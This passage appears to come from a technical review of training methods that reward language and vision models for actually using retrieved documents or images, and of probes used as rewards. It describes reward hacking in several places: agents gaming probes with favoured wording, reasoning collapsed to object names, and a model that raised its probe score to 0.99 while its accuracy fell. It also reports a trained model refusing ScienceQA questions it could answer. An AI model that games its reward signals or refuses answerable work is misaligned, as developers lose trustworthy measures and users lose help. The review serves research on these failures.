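Cheng and colleagues retrained the agents without individual parts of the reward. For these tests they report a combined score, TC, which gives 1 to a correct direct answer. A correct answer reached by searching gets 1 if it changes to match the replacement fact, 0.6 if it changes in some other way and 0.3 if it stays the same. The table shows the 3B results on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

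| Version | Correct answers | TC | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 36.8% | 0.972 | 2.81 |
| No bonus for relying on documents | 35.4% | 0.797 | 1.99 |
| No (1 − b) factor after a search | 34.7% | 0.877 | 3.12 |
| (1 − b) shuffled between questions | 34.1% | 0.869 | 3.20 |
| No bonus for direct answers | 35.2% | 0.915 | 2.95 |
| No cost for repeated search | 33.8% | 0.920 | 3.58 |
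| Probes never refitted | 35.7% | 0.906 | 3.23 |

Removing the bonus for relying on documents caused the largest fall in TC but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Even without this bonus, the agent was 8.7 points more accurate than Search-R1, which scored 26.7 percent. The agent still had a penalty for repeated search and a bonus for direct answers that grows with b, whereas Search-R1 had a fixed bonus. Most of the accuracy gain over Search-R1 on this dataset therefore does not depend on d.

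Some of the other settings had puzzling effects. Raising the penalty for repeated search from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of searches per question from 2.81 to 3.57, when it should have discouraged them, and accuracy fell to 33.4 percent. Refitting the probes every 10 updates instead of every 25 gave 33.3 percent, worse than never refitting them. The 7B agents showed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues note that search counts need not change smoothly with a coefficient once the agent has retrained. A developer who adopts the method for another task will probably need to tune the settings again.

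### Refitting the probes as the agent changes

Training changes which questions the model can answer from memory, how it reasons, and the activations that the probes read. Every 25 updates or so, Search-G1 takes a frozen copy of the latest model, repeats both tests on the 300 calibration questions, and trains new probes. Cheng and colleagues compared these with the original probes at checkpoint 150 on 2WikiMultiHopQA:

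| Probe | AUROC, never refitted | AUROC, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| d, 3B | 0.589 | 0.878 |
| d, 7B | 0.608 | 0.891 |
| b, 3B | 0.482 | 0.786 |
| b, 7B | 0.501 | 0.804 |

A probe that worked well at the start performed close to chance by this point, so validating a probe once, before training, is not enough. In the ablation, though, agents trained with the original probes throughout lost only about one point of accuracy, which again suggests that much of the benefit came from parts of the reward that don't need an accurate probe.

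The fall in AUROC has two possible causes. The agent's responses may have drifted away from those the probes learned from, which would make the probes' scores noisy. Or the agent may have learned to write responses that score a high d without depending on the documents, which would be gaming the audit.

Two further measurements, which Cheng and colleagues do not report, could distinguish gaming from drift. The first is the direction of the errors. Gaming should mostly produce a growing number of answers that survive deletion despite a high d, while there is no reason to expect drift alone to favor that error. For the second, a developer could train another agent for the same number of updates with the outcome reward alone and apply the original probes to it. If the probes' AUROC fell just as far, the pressure to raise d could not be the main cause.

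Refitting the probe can expose wording that fools the probe but not the deletion test, as long as that wording appears in the calibration responses. But the new probe also inherits any faults in the deletion test. For example, an agent that learned to answer "unknown" whenever its documents were removed would get a high d even for answers from memory. Search-G1 agents rarely kept their original answers in the replacement test, which is evidence that they had not learned to do this.

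A high AUROC can also overstate how useful d is for training. The probe could achieve it by detecting questions on which documents usually matter, but GRPO needs differences between responses to the same question. The correlation of 0.41 with human support was computed from differences within each group, so d does carry some information about how responses to the same question differ.

### Computing the contrast directly

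Some methods do without a probe and calculate how much the documents raise the probability of the text the model has written. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use

E = log p(response | all documents) − log p(response | all documents except the most important one)

where the most important document is the supporting one whose removal lowers the probability most. The method sets E to zero if it is below a threshold, divides it by √T, where T is the number of tokens in the response, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1 within each group. It then multiplies this by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The multiplication withholds the reward from what Tan and colleagues call "faithfully wrong" answers, which accurately repeat a mistaken document.

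Dividing by √T only partly removes the advantage of long responses. If every token contributes equally to E, a response four times as long still scores twice as high. Some tokens that have little to do with using evidence also receive high scores. In an example that Tan and colleagues analyze, these include the identifying numbers of cited documents, which score highly along with the facts taken from those documents. A model could therefore raise its score by mentioning a document's number, because that number becomes less likely when the document is removed.

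Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep a model's own knowledge from helping. Models trained with this reward scored more than three points higher than comparable models trained without it. Because recall doesn't help on PRGB, this gain is better evidence that the models read the documents than a gain on ordinary questions would be.

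Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, score the agent's next step after each search. Their method, CIPO, calculates

s = (1/m) × [log p(next step | documents visible) − log p(next step | documents hidden)]

where the next step consists of m tokens of reasoning and the following search query. To hide the documents, CIPO blocks attention from these tokens to the latest search results, so the text and its length stay the same. This avoids some of the disruption that deletion causes. It also tests the agent right after it receives the documents, before a long chain of reasoning can copy them, although later tokens in the step can still read what earlier ones copied.

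The log-ratio behind s, averaged over the steps the agent might write, equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the documents shift the agent's choices. It does not distinguish good shifts from bad ones, so a step can be rewarded as much for following a misleading document as for following a helpful one. CIPO adds a separate reward for the final answer to counter this, but a step can still receive credit for using documents when that answer is wrong. Guo and colleagues report that CIPO made agents rely less on prior guesses and beat earlier methods on most of seven question-answering benchmarks.

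Both contrasts score existing text, which takes much less compute than generating a new answer without the documents. Search-G1's probes also need the frozen copy to process each response, so they use far less compute than regenerating answers but may use about as much as CIPO. The probes also estimate whether the agent needed to search at all, which neither contrast does. Cheng and colleagues did not test CTRL-RAG or CIPO, so it is unclear which approach works best.

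All three methods use reference answers during training, and CTRL-RAG also needs labels that identify the supporting documents. Search-G1's results come from short answers and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where a program can easily check whether an answer has changed. In a long research report, deleting a document would almost always change some wording, so the test would have to compare individual claims. On the live web, search results could also change between calibrations, so the probes would need updating as both the agent and its sources changed.

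## Training with altered images and documents

Search-G1 tests dependence by deleting retrieved text, but deletion can change an answer just by disrupting the input. A training method can control for this by altering an irrelevant part of the input as well. The answer should lose support when the relevant part changes and keep it when an irrelevant part changes. For an answer y, the difference between the two effects is the margin:

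M = [log p(y | original) − log p(y | relevant part altered)] − average of [log p(y | original) − log p(y | irrelevant part altered)]

Three hypothetical models look at a photo of three dogs in a park and answer "three". The table gives the probability that each model still answers "three" when a program hides the dogs, and when it instead hides a patch of grass of the same size.

| Model | Original | Dogs hidden | Grass hidden | M |
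|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the dogs | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.34 |
| Guesses from the question | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Reacts to any hidden patch | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Without the grass as a control, the model that reacts to any hidden patch would score as well as the one that counts.

Several related methods lack this control. *CFPO* (2026) rewards a model when its output probabilities change with the visual evidence, even if the new output is no better. *ProSR* (2026) penalizes a response only if the model gives the same final answer for a blank image, and the penalty depends on how similarly the model's uncertainty rises and falls with the original and blank images. *VC-OPD* (2026) uses altered images in distillation, in which a teacher scores the model's own responses and the model learns from those scores.

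### Hiding image regions

*Evidence-RL* (2026) applies the margin to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its training set has 15,314 questions about photos from COCO, a collection in which people have drawn boxes around objects. The questions cover counts, attributes and positions.

For each question, a program uses an object's bounding box from the question's metadata as the evidence region. Nobody drew the box specifically for that question, so it may not contain the detail that decides the answer. The program then picks three control regions, each with the same area as the box and little overlap with it.

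The model represents an image as a grid of tokens. To hide a region, the program replaces its tokens with the average of the neighboring ones. This removes the region's detail but keeps it similar to its surroundings. Averaging separated evidence regions from others slightly better (AUC 0.669) than replacing the tokens with zeros (0.641) or random noise (0.629).

For each region, the program measures the drop s in the answer's log-probability. The margin is

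m = tanh[(s_evidence − μ) / (σ + ε)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three control drops, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. The margin enters the GRPO reward as

reward = correctness × g(m) + 0.1 × m, with g(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(m / 0.2)]

A correct answer keeps 88 percent of its credit at m = 0.2, half at m = 0, and 12 percent at m = −0.2. In one example, two responses correctly stated that a car had four wheels. One assumed the usual two at the front and two at the back, while the other found one at the front, two at the back and a spare. The second response earned about seven times the reward of the first.

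Dividing by σ makes the reward sensitive to small effects. If the control drops are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, an evidence drop of 0.18 puts m above 0.9. In that case, an answer whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.67 receives nearly as much reward as one whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20.

The formula also doesn't always rank correct answers above wrong ones. If correctness is 1 or 0, a wrong answer with m = 1 earns 0.1, about the same as a correct answer with m = −0.2. *Evidence-RL* describes correctness as the dominant influence. This is true for most values of m, whereas Search-G1's reward guarantees it.

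The signal is noisy. In a test on 500 counting questions, hiding the evidence region had a larger effect than hiding the controls in 63.4 percent of cases, and an equal or smaller effect in the rest. For questions about whether an object is present, the figure was 55.0 percent. With blank images, the figures fell to 40.4 and 44.8 percent, so the signal comes from the image.

### Results on nine benchmarks

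*Evidence-RL* tested four models on nine benchmarks, five that stress visual detail and four of general reasoning. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.7 | 60.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.2 | 67.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6 | 71.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.5 | 73.8 | 11.3 |

No score fell on any benchmark for any model. Among methods that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the next best, SophiaVL-R1, averaged 64.0.

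These gains could come from the extra training rather than the margin, so the most useful comparison is with a second Qwen3.5-9B trained on the same data for the same number of steps but rewarded only for correctness. It averaged 61.2, slightly worse than before training and 12.6 points below the model trained with the margin.

The 12.6-point gap probably overstates the benefit of the margin. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored lower on average than the older Qwen3-VL-8B. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false descriptions, it scored 47.2 against 72.9. That low score could reflect badly formatted or unfinished answers, which any training might fix. On VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple shapes, training with the correctness reward alone raised the score from 46.4 to 72.9, and training with the margin raised it to 73.1. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the model trained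 for correctness alone fell from 66.2 to 36.0. Much of the gap therefore comes from damage done by correctness-only training, which the margin avoided. The 1.3-point gain on Qwen3-VL-8B may be a better guide to what the method adds to a model that already works well, though that model had no matched comparison.

Better evidence that the models use the image comes from FREAK, a benchmark of pictures that contradict expectations, such as a rickshaw with three tires. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 12.2 to 26.4, but SophiaVL-R1 reached 24.2 without a reward for depending on image regions.

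Training also made the model refuse some questions it could have answered. Some items in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, come with a blank image. When asked whether the mass of a cement truck is 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces, the original model chose 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it could not tell from the image. *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behavior, but general knowledge is enough to answer the question. Accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by just 0.27 points on average.

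A second version of the reward averaged the margin over the whole reasoning text instead of the final answer. The model earned more reward by shortening its reasoning to object names. On counting questions, the average length was 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds/2". Its benchmark gain averaged 10.6 points, slightly less than the standard version's 11.3.

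### Testing with pairs of images

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 687 pairs of images to test whether a model's answers change with the evidence. The images in each pair share a question but differ in one detail that changes the right answer. Among pairs where the model gets at least one answer right, the collapse rate is the share where it gives the same answer to both images.

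Five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, to use tools such as zooming, had collapse rates between 42.6 and 53.0 percent, compared with 53.0 percent for the original model and 5.8 percent for GPT-5.5. None of the five was trained with a reward for the margin, so the result is not evidence against that reward. It does show that training a model to inspect an image does not necessarily make its answers follow the image.

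Zhu and colleagues also made edits of the same size to irrelevant parts of the images. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 40 percent of these edits, so some of its apparent sensitivity to evidence was instability. A developer could hold out pairs like these to audit a model trained on a margin.

### Sound steps that do not support the answer

An editor can change a single fact in a document and work out the new answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses documents edited this way to train models on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages.

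They began with a failure that step-by-step checks miss. They asked Qwen3-8B which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly wrote that *Moonstruck*'s director, Norman Jewison, was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s director, Nicole Holofcener, in 1960. It also correctly wrote that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

Human annotators studied 2,598 responses from three models. In 313, the reasoning either did not address the question or did not establish the answer the model gave. In 145 of these (46 percent), the documents and earlier steps still supported every step, a mismatch Chu and colleagues call the local-global gap. In 69 of the 145, the reasoning established the right answer but the model gave a different one, as in the film example. In 51, the reasoning addressed something the question did not ask for, and in the other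 25 it was incomplete.

Standard tools for checking claims against evidence caught at most 11.0 percent of the 145 cases when set to flag no more than 5 percent of reliable responses. A language model that judged only whether the reasoning established the answer caught 42.8 percent.

### Paired edits and margin losses

The training method, E-CLOSURE, uses three versions of each question. In an example from Chu and colleagues, the question is where Ada, who wrote a novel, was born.

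| Version | Question asks for | Document gives birthplace as | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Country | Paris, France | France |
| Edited evidence | Country | Berlin, Germany | Germany |
| Edited question | City | Paris, France | Paris |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and checked these versions, producing 2,566 sets for training. Human auditors approved 290 of 300 sampled sets.

The model first learns to write the right reasoning and answer for each version. Extra loss terms then compare two possible outputs for the same input, one that fits and one taken from another version:

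Δ = ℓ(fitting output | input) − ℓ(other output | input)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The comparisons cover three links:

- Evidence to step. When the document changes, the model should change its preference at the first step that uses the edited fact.
- Question to reasoning. When the question changes, the model should prefer different reasoning.
- Reasoning to answer. When the reasoning changes, the model should prefer a different answer.

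Each link has a margin in both directions, which makes six. The full loss is

loss = generation loss + average of h(0.5 − Δ), with h(t) = 0.1 × log(1 + e^(t/0.1))

The penalty h is about 0.40 at Δ = 0.1 but is small once Δ passes 0.5, falling to about 0.01 at Δ = 0.7. A model that always prefers "France" by 2 would have Δ = 2 for the original reasoning and Δ = −2 for the edited reasoning, for a penalty of 2.5, so a fixed preference can't satisfy both directions. Unlike a GRPO reward, this loss is differentiable. But it includes no edits to irrelevant passages, so it doesn't directly train the model to ignore them.

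### What the paired training improved

Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B and tested them on 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset. "Reliable reasoning" means that every step has support and the reasoning establishes the answer.

| Training | Correct answers | Reliable reasoning | Local-global gap |
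|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Original examples | 87.8% | 81.9% | 10.7% |
| Original and edited examples | 88.7% | 83.1% | 10.4% |
| Edited examples and whole-response margins | 90.5% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| E-CLOSURE | 92.8% | 89.0% | 6.2% |

The methods in the two middle rows with edited examples use the same data as E-CLOSURE, so E-CLOSURE's lead over them comes from using a separate margin for each link. A single margin for the whole response gives the answer little influence because the answer is much shorter than the reasoning.

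The gap remained more common than in the untrained models. This is partly because a response must have sound steps to count as having the gap, and training raised the share with sound steps from 75.5 to 95.2 percent. Among responses with sound steps, the share with the gap fell from about 7.2 to 6.5 percent. Most remaining cases were on MuSiQue, where the gap affected 12 to 19 percent of responses.

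On Qwen3-8B, the full method produced reliable reasoning for 87.3 percent of questions. Removing the margins for one link lowered this to 83.1 percent for the link from evidence to step, 81.2 percent for question to reasoning, and 83.0 percent for reasoning to answer. Keeping all three links but only one direction lowered it to 80.5 percent.

In a test on 286 development questions, models trained with E-CLOSURE switched their preferred answer every time the reasoning changed, 25 percentage points more often than the untrained models. When the evidence changed, they switched their preferred version of the affected step only 1.7 points more often than the untrained models, and no more often than models trained on the edited examples without margins. The margins therefore mostly strengthened the links that come after the evidence enters the reasoning.

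The perfect result for answers has a drawback, because a model trained this way may be less likely to correct the error in its final answer if it misreads a document. In this test, as in training, the document still gives the original fact while the reasoning gives the edited one. The model learns to answer "Germany" after reasoning that puts Ada's birth in Berlin, even when the document says Paris. Another limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol both created the training data and graded the results, though its grades agreed with human labels on at least 97 percent of responses for each criterion.

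### A controlled audit with medical images

In *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, Wang (2026) tested whether training with altered images leads to better decisions. Wang followed one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from its training objective to its answers on PMC-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from medical papers.

Wang tested the model on 2,000 questions, each with the original image, with no image, and with a shuffled image from another question. The visual-benefit rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly with the original image but wrongly with the shuffled one.

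| Model | Original image | No image | Shuffled image | Visual-benefit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.70% | 36.45% | 31.25% | 29.05% |
| After supervised training | 52.80% | 36.20% | 34.55% | 26.65% |
| After further GRPO | 52.60% | 36.70% | 34.50% | 26.60% |

Supervised training on 10,000 questions raised accuracy by 1.10 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.85 to 3.05) but lowered the visual-benefit rate by 2.40 points (−4.25 to −0.55). The model gained a visual benefit on 155 questions and lost one on 203. One question asked what a panel showed, and the right answer was hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the brain. Before training, the model chose this answer only when given the original image. Afterward, it chose the same answer when given any image or none.

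Plain GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and formatting, then made little difference. Rewards differed within about 70 percent of the groups of four responses, so a lack of training signal does not explain the result.

### An evidence score on the wrong tokens

Wang then added an objective for using the image. For questions that the model answered correctly only with the original image, the evidence score was

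d = ℓ(original) − max[ℓ(no image), ℓ(shuffled image)]

Here ℓ is the correct option's logit, its raw score before the softmax. The loss penalized low values of d. For questions that the model also got right without an image, it used only the shuffled comparison, at half the weight. The remaining questions had no evidence term, so the objective could strengthen existing benefits from images but did not directly create new ones.

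The first version rated the answer options on a token sequence that the model usually did not produce. The model had to write its answer between two tags. The scorer assumed that the bracket ending the opening tag and the answer letter were separate tokens, but the model usually wrote them as a single token. On 1,500 validation questions with the original image, the scorer's top option differed from the model's answer 60.4 percent of the time. Without an image, the rate of disagreement was 76.4 percent, about what random choice among four letters would give.

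This version's own scores showed an improvement in the model's use of evidence, but the improvement over plain GRPO disappeared when Wang scored the tokens the model actually wrote.

### Comparing at equal training exposure

The second version used the correct tokens. Wang compared it with plain GRPO after the same number of training prompts. This comparison separates the effects of the evidence objective from changes that ordinary training also produces.

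| Training prompts | Rise in d since the start, training questions | Difference in d from plain GRPO, validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | +0.214 | −0.018 (−0.034 to −0.003) |
| 1,000 | +0.367 | −0.001 (−0.018 to 0.016) |
| 2,000 | +0.429 | +0.013 (−0.004 to 0.031) |

The score rose steadily on the training questions. On validation questions, it was lower than under plain GRPO at first and only slightly higher at the end, and the interval for the difference includes zero. Accuracy and the visual-benefit rate showed no stable advantage either.

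Wang also checked whether changes in d correlated with changes in the decision, measured as the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong option with the original image. Across 188 questions, the Spearman rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean that both changes rank the questions in the same order. The correct option's own logit is part of both measures, and after adjusting for it, the correlation was −0.07 and indistinguishable from zero. For one question about a microscopy technique, d rose from 1.375 to 1.500 while the correct option's lead fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

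One reason is that d compares raw logits from different runs. Adding 1 to every option's logit with the original image raises d by 1 but doesn't change any probabilities. A model can therefore lower this loss without changing any decision.

This is a small study by a single author, with one model, one main dataset and one training run per method. Wang describes the analyses of the evidence objective as exploratory because they use the same validation questions that guided its development. Wang did not evaluate the objective on the 2,000 test questions. Some shuffled images came from a different type of scan or were not clinical images, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

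### Why the results differ

Model size alone does not explain the difference. The medical model has 3 billion parameters, fewer than any model Chu and colleagues trained, but *Evidence-RL* reports a 4.6-point gain for the same 3B model.

The amount of training may matter more. Wang used at most 8,000 responses (four for each of 2,000 prompts). *Evidence-RL* used at least 64,000 (2,000 updates with groups of 32) and a learning rate ten times as high. In Wang's runs, d rose between 500 and 2,000 prompts, so a longer run might have produced a clear benefit.

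Models also learn different things from these alterations. Replacing a whole medical figure changes relevant and irrelevant content together, so a model can lower its score for the correct option by detecting that the image doesn't fit the question. *Evidence-RL* hides one region and subtracts the effect of hiding others. E-CLOSURE supplies a new correct answer for each edit, so the model learns what to answer when the evidence changes. Training with shuffled images supplies no new answer and only lowers the score of the old one.

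The studies also differ in what they measure. *Evidence-RL* and E-CLOSURE use log-probabilities, which don't change when every option's logit rises by the same amount. One reports benchmark accuracy as its main result and the other reports graded reasoning, while the medical audit tracked whether individual answers needed the image. A model could improve on the first two measures without improving on the third. Training one model with the region-based reward and another with plain GRPO, at equal exposure on PMC-VQA, then testing both with original and shuffled images, would show whether the methods really differ.

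## Using probes on internal activations as rewards

Search-G1 used probes to avoid running resource-intensive tests on every response. Other researchers have used probes instead of a large model or a web search to make judgments, such as whether a factual claim is true. Most of this work does not measure evidence use, but it shows what can happen to both the model and the probe when the probe supplies the reward.

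### Replacing an expensive judge with a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect examples of a model's output and have an expensive judge label them. The judge can be a person, a larger model or a test such as deleting a document.
2. Run a model on the examples, save its activations, and train a probe to predict the labels.
3. Check the probe's accuracy and calibration on new examples.
4. Use the probe's score as the reward during reinforcement learning.

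In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label whether answers met the criteria in a grading rubric. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of a small frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B. On science questions, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 against GPT-4o's labels. The same model's written verdicts reached only 0.443, so its activations held information that its text did not reliably express.

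Training with GRPO on the probe's score raised a model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training on the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long as scoring with the probe. A probe also learns the mistakes of the judge that labels its training data. In a human audit of 600 of GPT-4o's labels, weighted agreement was 90.9 percent.

A probe that predicts falsehood is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the claims it scores at 0.8 are false. AUROC does not measure calibration. A probe that gives every false claim 0.51 and every true claim 0.49 has a perfect AUROC, but its scores are useless as probabilities. Calibration matters whenever a developer compares the score with a fixed cutoff or combines it with other rewards.

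### The four probes in RLFR

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) turns the procedure into a full training system called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The team works at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models and sells tools for training them. Goodfire's web article about the method, also titled *Features as Rewards*, advertises the company's model-design platform, Silico, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

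Prasad and colleagues aimed to reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported claims) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice with web search. It labeled 65.5 percent of the claims supported and 22.9 percent unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

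They used these labels, and further labels for attempted corrections, to train four probes on the original Gemma's activations:

- The localization probe finds the words that make up a checkable claim, such as a name or date.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. Its AUROC was 0.94 on validation data.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction replaces the false claim with a true one.
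- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the part of the claim that is wrong.

All four are small neural networks that use attention to combine information from several tokens, so they are more flexible than a linear probe.

When the classification probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, Gemma gets a separate prompt to maintain, correct or retract it. Before training, only 14.7 percent of the corrections of false claims that Gemini graded succeeded. Retractions succeeded 69.4 percent of the time. They are easier because Gemma doesn't have to supply the right answer.

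### From probe scores to rewards

The main part of the reward is

correction reward = clip(p_c)

retraction reward = 0.65 × clip(p_r − λ)

where p_c and p_r are the scores from the correction and retraction probes, and clip limits a value to between 0.1 and 0.95. The original Gemma also screens each response. Unreadable text earns −0.2, and a response that is too vague or that mentions the correction exercise earns 0. Choosing to maintain the claim also earns 0.

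The number λ keeps the model from always choosing the easier option. It rises when more than 40 percent of responses are retractions and falls when fewer are. With λ = 0, a retraction that scores 0.9 earns a reward of 0.585, so a correction with only a 60 percent chance of being right earns slightly more. If the probes are well calibrated, the reward therefore encourages some fairly uncertain corrections.

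Calibration also affects the size of each update. RLFR subtracts the group's average but, unlike standard GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so larger differences in the probe's score have more effect.

Training lasted 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, and that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

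### Where the 58 percent reduction comes from

On 999 test questions, the trained model produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original when the probes were running and the model chose among 32 attempts at each correction. The table breaks this down, using averages calculated from the published counts for three training runs.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
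| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model with the probes off | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections left in the text as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Hallucinations that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 10-point improvement comes from the change in the weights. The reward applied to corrections and retractions, not to the original answers, so the improvement is a side effect of learning to correct errors. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by making fewer claims.

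The largest part, 35 points, comes from leaving each correction in the answer and letting the model continue from there. A correction can stop the model from building on a false claim, and it may also make the model more cautious. The number of claims fell to about 59 per answer, a drop too small to explain most of the reduction.

The last 13 points are a net figure. The corrections resolved about 3.1 hallucinations per answer, but the model also wrongly disputed about 0.9 true claims.

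### What training adds to run-time intervention

Prasad and colleagues also report a 31 percent reduction for the trained model when the system records corrections separately instead of leaving them in the text. The untrained model achieves the same reduction with the same monitoring when corrections stay in the text. Both results depend on the probes running, so the match does not establish that training and post-hoc intervention work equally well. The next table separates the effects, again using the published counts. The model writes one correction for each flagged claim.

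| Probes at run time | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 10% |
| On, corrections recorded separately | 6% | 31% |
| On, corrections left in the text | 31% | 57% |

Post-hoc intervention alone reduced hallucinations three times as much as the change in the weights alone. Together, the two reduced hallucinations by 57 percent, so training made the intervention much more effective.

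The reward probes can also be used without training the model, to select the best of several corrections. The original model resolved 17 percent of flagged hallucinations with one attempt at each, and 34 percent when the probes were used to select from 256 attempts. The trained model resolved 52 percent with one attempt, so using the probes for training worked better than using them to select from the original model's attempts.

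Supervised training on the labeled corrections and retractions did less well. It gave a 39.4 percent reduction when corrections were left in the text and 9.6 percent when they were recorded separately. With the probes off, the training made almost no difference. This comparison is based on a single run.

### Mistakes that the reward encourages

The classification probe sometimes flags a true claim. Before training, Gemma kept 29 to 44 percent of these claims unchanged, depending on the run. After training, it almost never did, because keeping a claim always earned a reward of 0, even when the claim was true. A developer could address this by also rewarding the model for defending claims that the judge had verified.

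Leaving corrections in the text can also make an answer break down. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model made a valid correction about what the government had seized. It later retracted the case itself, claiming not to know of it, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3 percent of answers.

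On ten standard benchmarks of other abilities, nine scores stayed within about one point of the original model's, while MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the results, so an error it makes consistently could look like an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its judgments by hand.

### Frozen copies and live activations

During training, RLFR feeds the trained model's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and runs its reward probes on the copy's activations. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

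Let r be the probe's score and J the average reward. The gradient of J has two parts:

∇J = average of [r × ∇ log p(text)] + average of [∇r]

The ∇ log p term changes which texts the model is likely to write, while the ∇r term changes the score of the same text by changing the activations. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, a text's score does not depend on the weights being trained, so ∇r is zero.

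Suppose a model writes that a company opened in 1996, and a linear probe for truth scores this claim 0.27. If the developer trains through the model's own activations, training can shift them along the probe's direction until the score reaches 0.73, while the model still writes 1996. If the probe reads a frozen copy's activations instead, the same text will keep scoring 0.27, so the model can only raise its score by writing something else.

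A developer can also run a probe on the activations of the model being trained and use its score as an ordinary reward, without passing a gradient through the probe, so the update leaves out ∇r. The activations still change during training, so the same text can get a different score later. Search-G1 refits its probes for this reason.

Even with a frozen copy, a model can find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. If true claims in the probe's training data usually came with exact dates, the probe may have learned to respond to dates. The model could then raise its reward by adding dates, whether or not they are right. Prasad and colleagues argue that learning to correct errors was easier than evading the probe in their experiment, but they accept that more training could change this.

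### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a clear case of a model gaming a probe through its text. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly.

A linear probe trained on the activations at the end of the reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.98. Using the probe only to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

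They then used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 steps. Accuracy during training fell from 57 to 32 percent, while the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, which they updated to the latest version each round, and no gradient passed through it.

The cause was easier to see in a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model. The model had learned to write in a style that was more common in correct solutions in the probe's training data. Every response contained at least three stock features, such as "step by step" or numbered steps, compared with 15 percent of responses after ordinary training. In one response, the model tried to make 25 from the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

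Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two ways of limiting the probe's influence. In one, they multiplied its score by the program's score, which is at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. In the other, they used the probe to choose which four of eight responses to train on, while the rewards still came from the program. Neither method caused a collapse. Accuracy on the first answer in each response was 61.1 and 59.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent after ordinary training, but neither gain was significant in their more cautious analysis.

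A further option is to use the probe as a baseline, the amount subtracted from a reward to reduce noise:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average of the probe's scores for the other responses

Here rᵢ is the program's score for response i. If a correct answer earns 1 and the other responses have an average probe score of 0.6, its advantage is 0.4. The baseline does not depend on response i, so it does not change the average direction of training, and training does not reward the model for raising its probe score. The probe should therefore be harmless in this role, but only the mathematical argument supports this, because Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this version and did not test it.

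The study is a report for a Stanford course. It tested the probe as a reward on one small model and one arithmetic game, and did not repeat the experiment on its larger model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The result shows that an accurate probe can fail badly as a reward, but not how often this happens.

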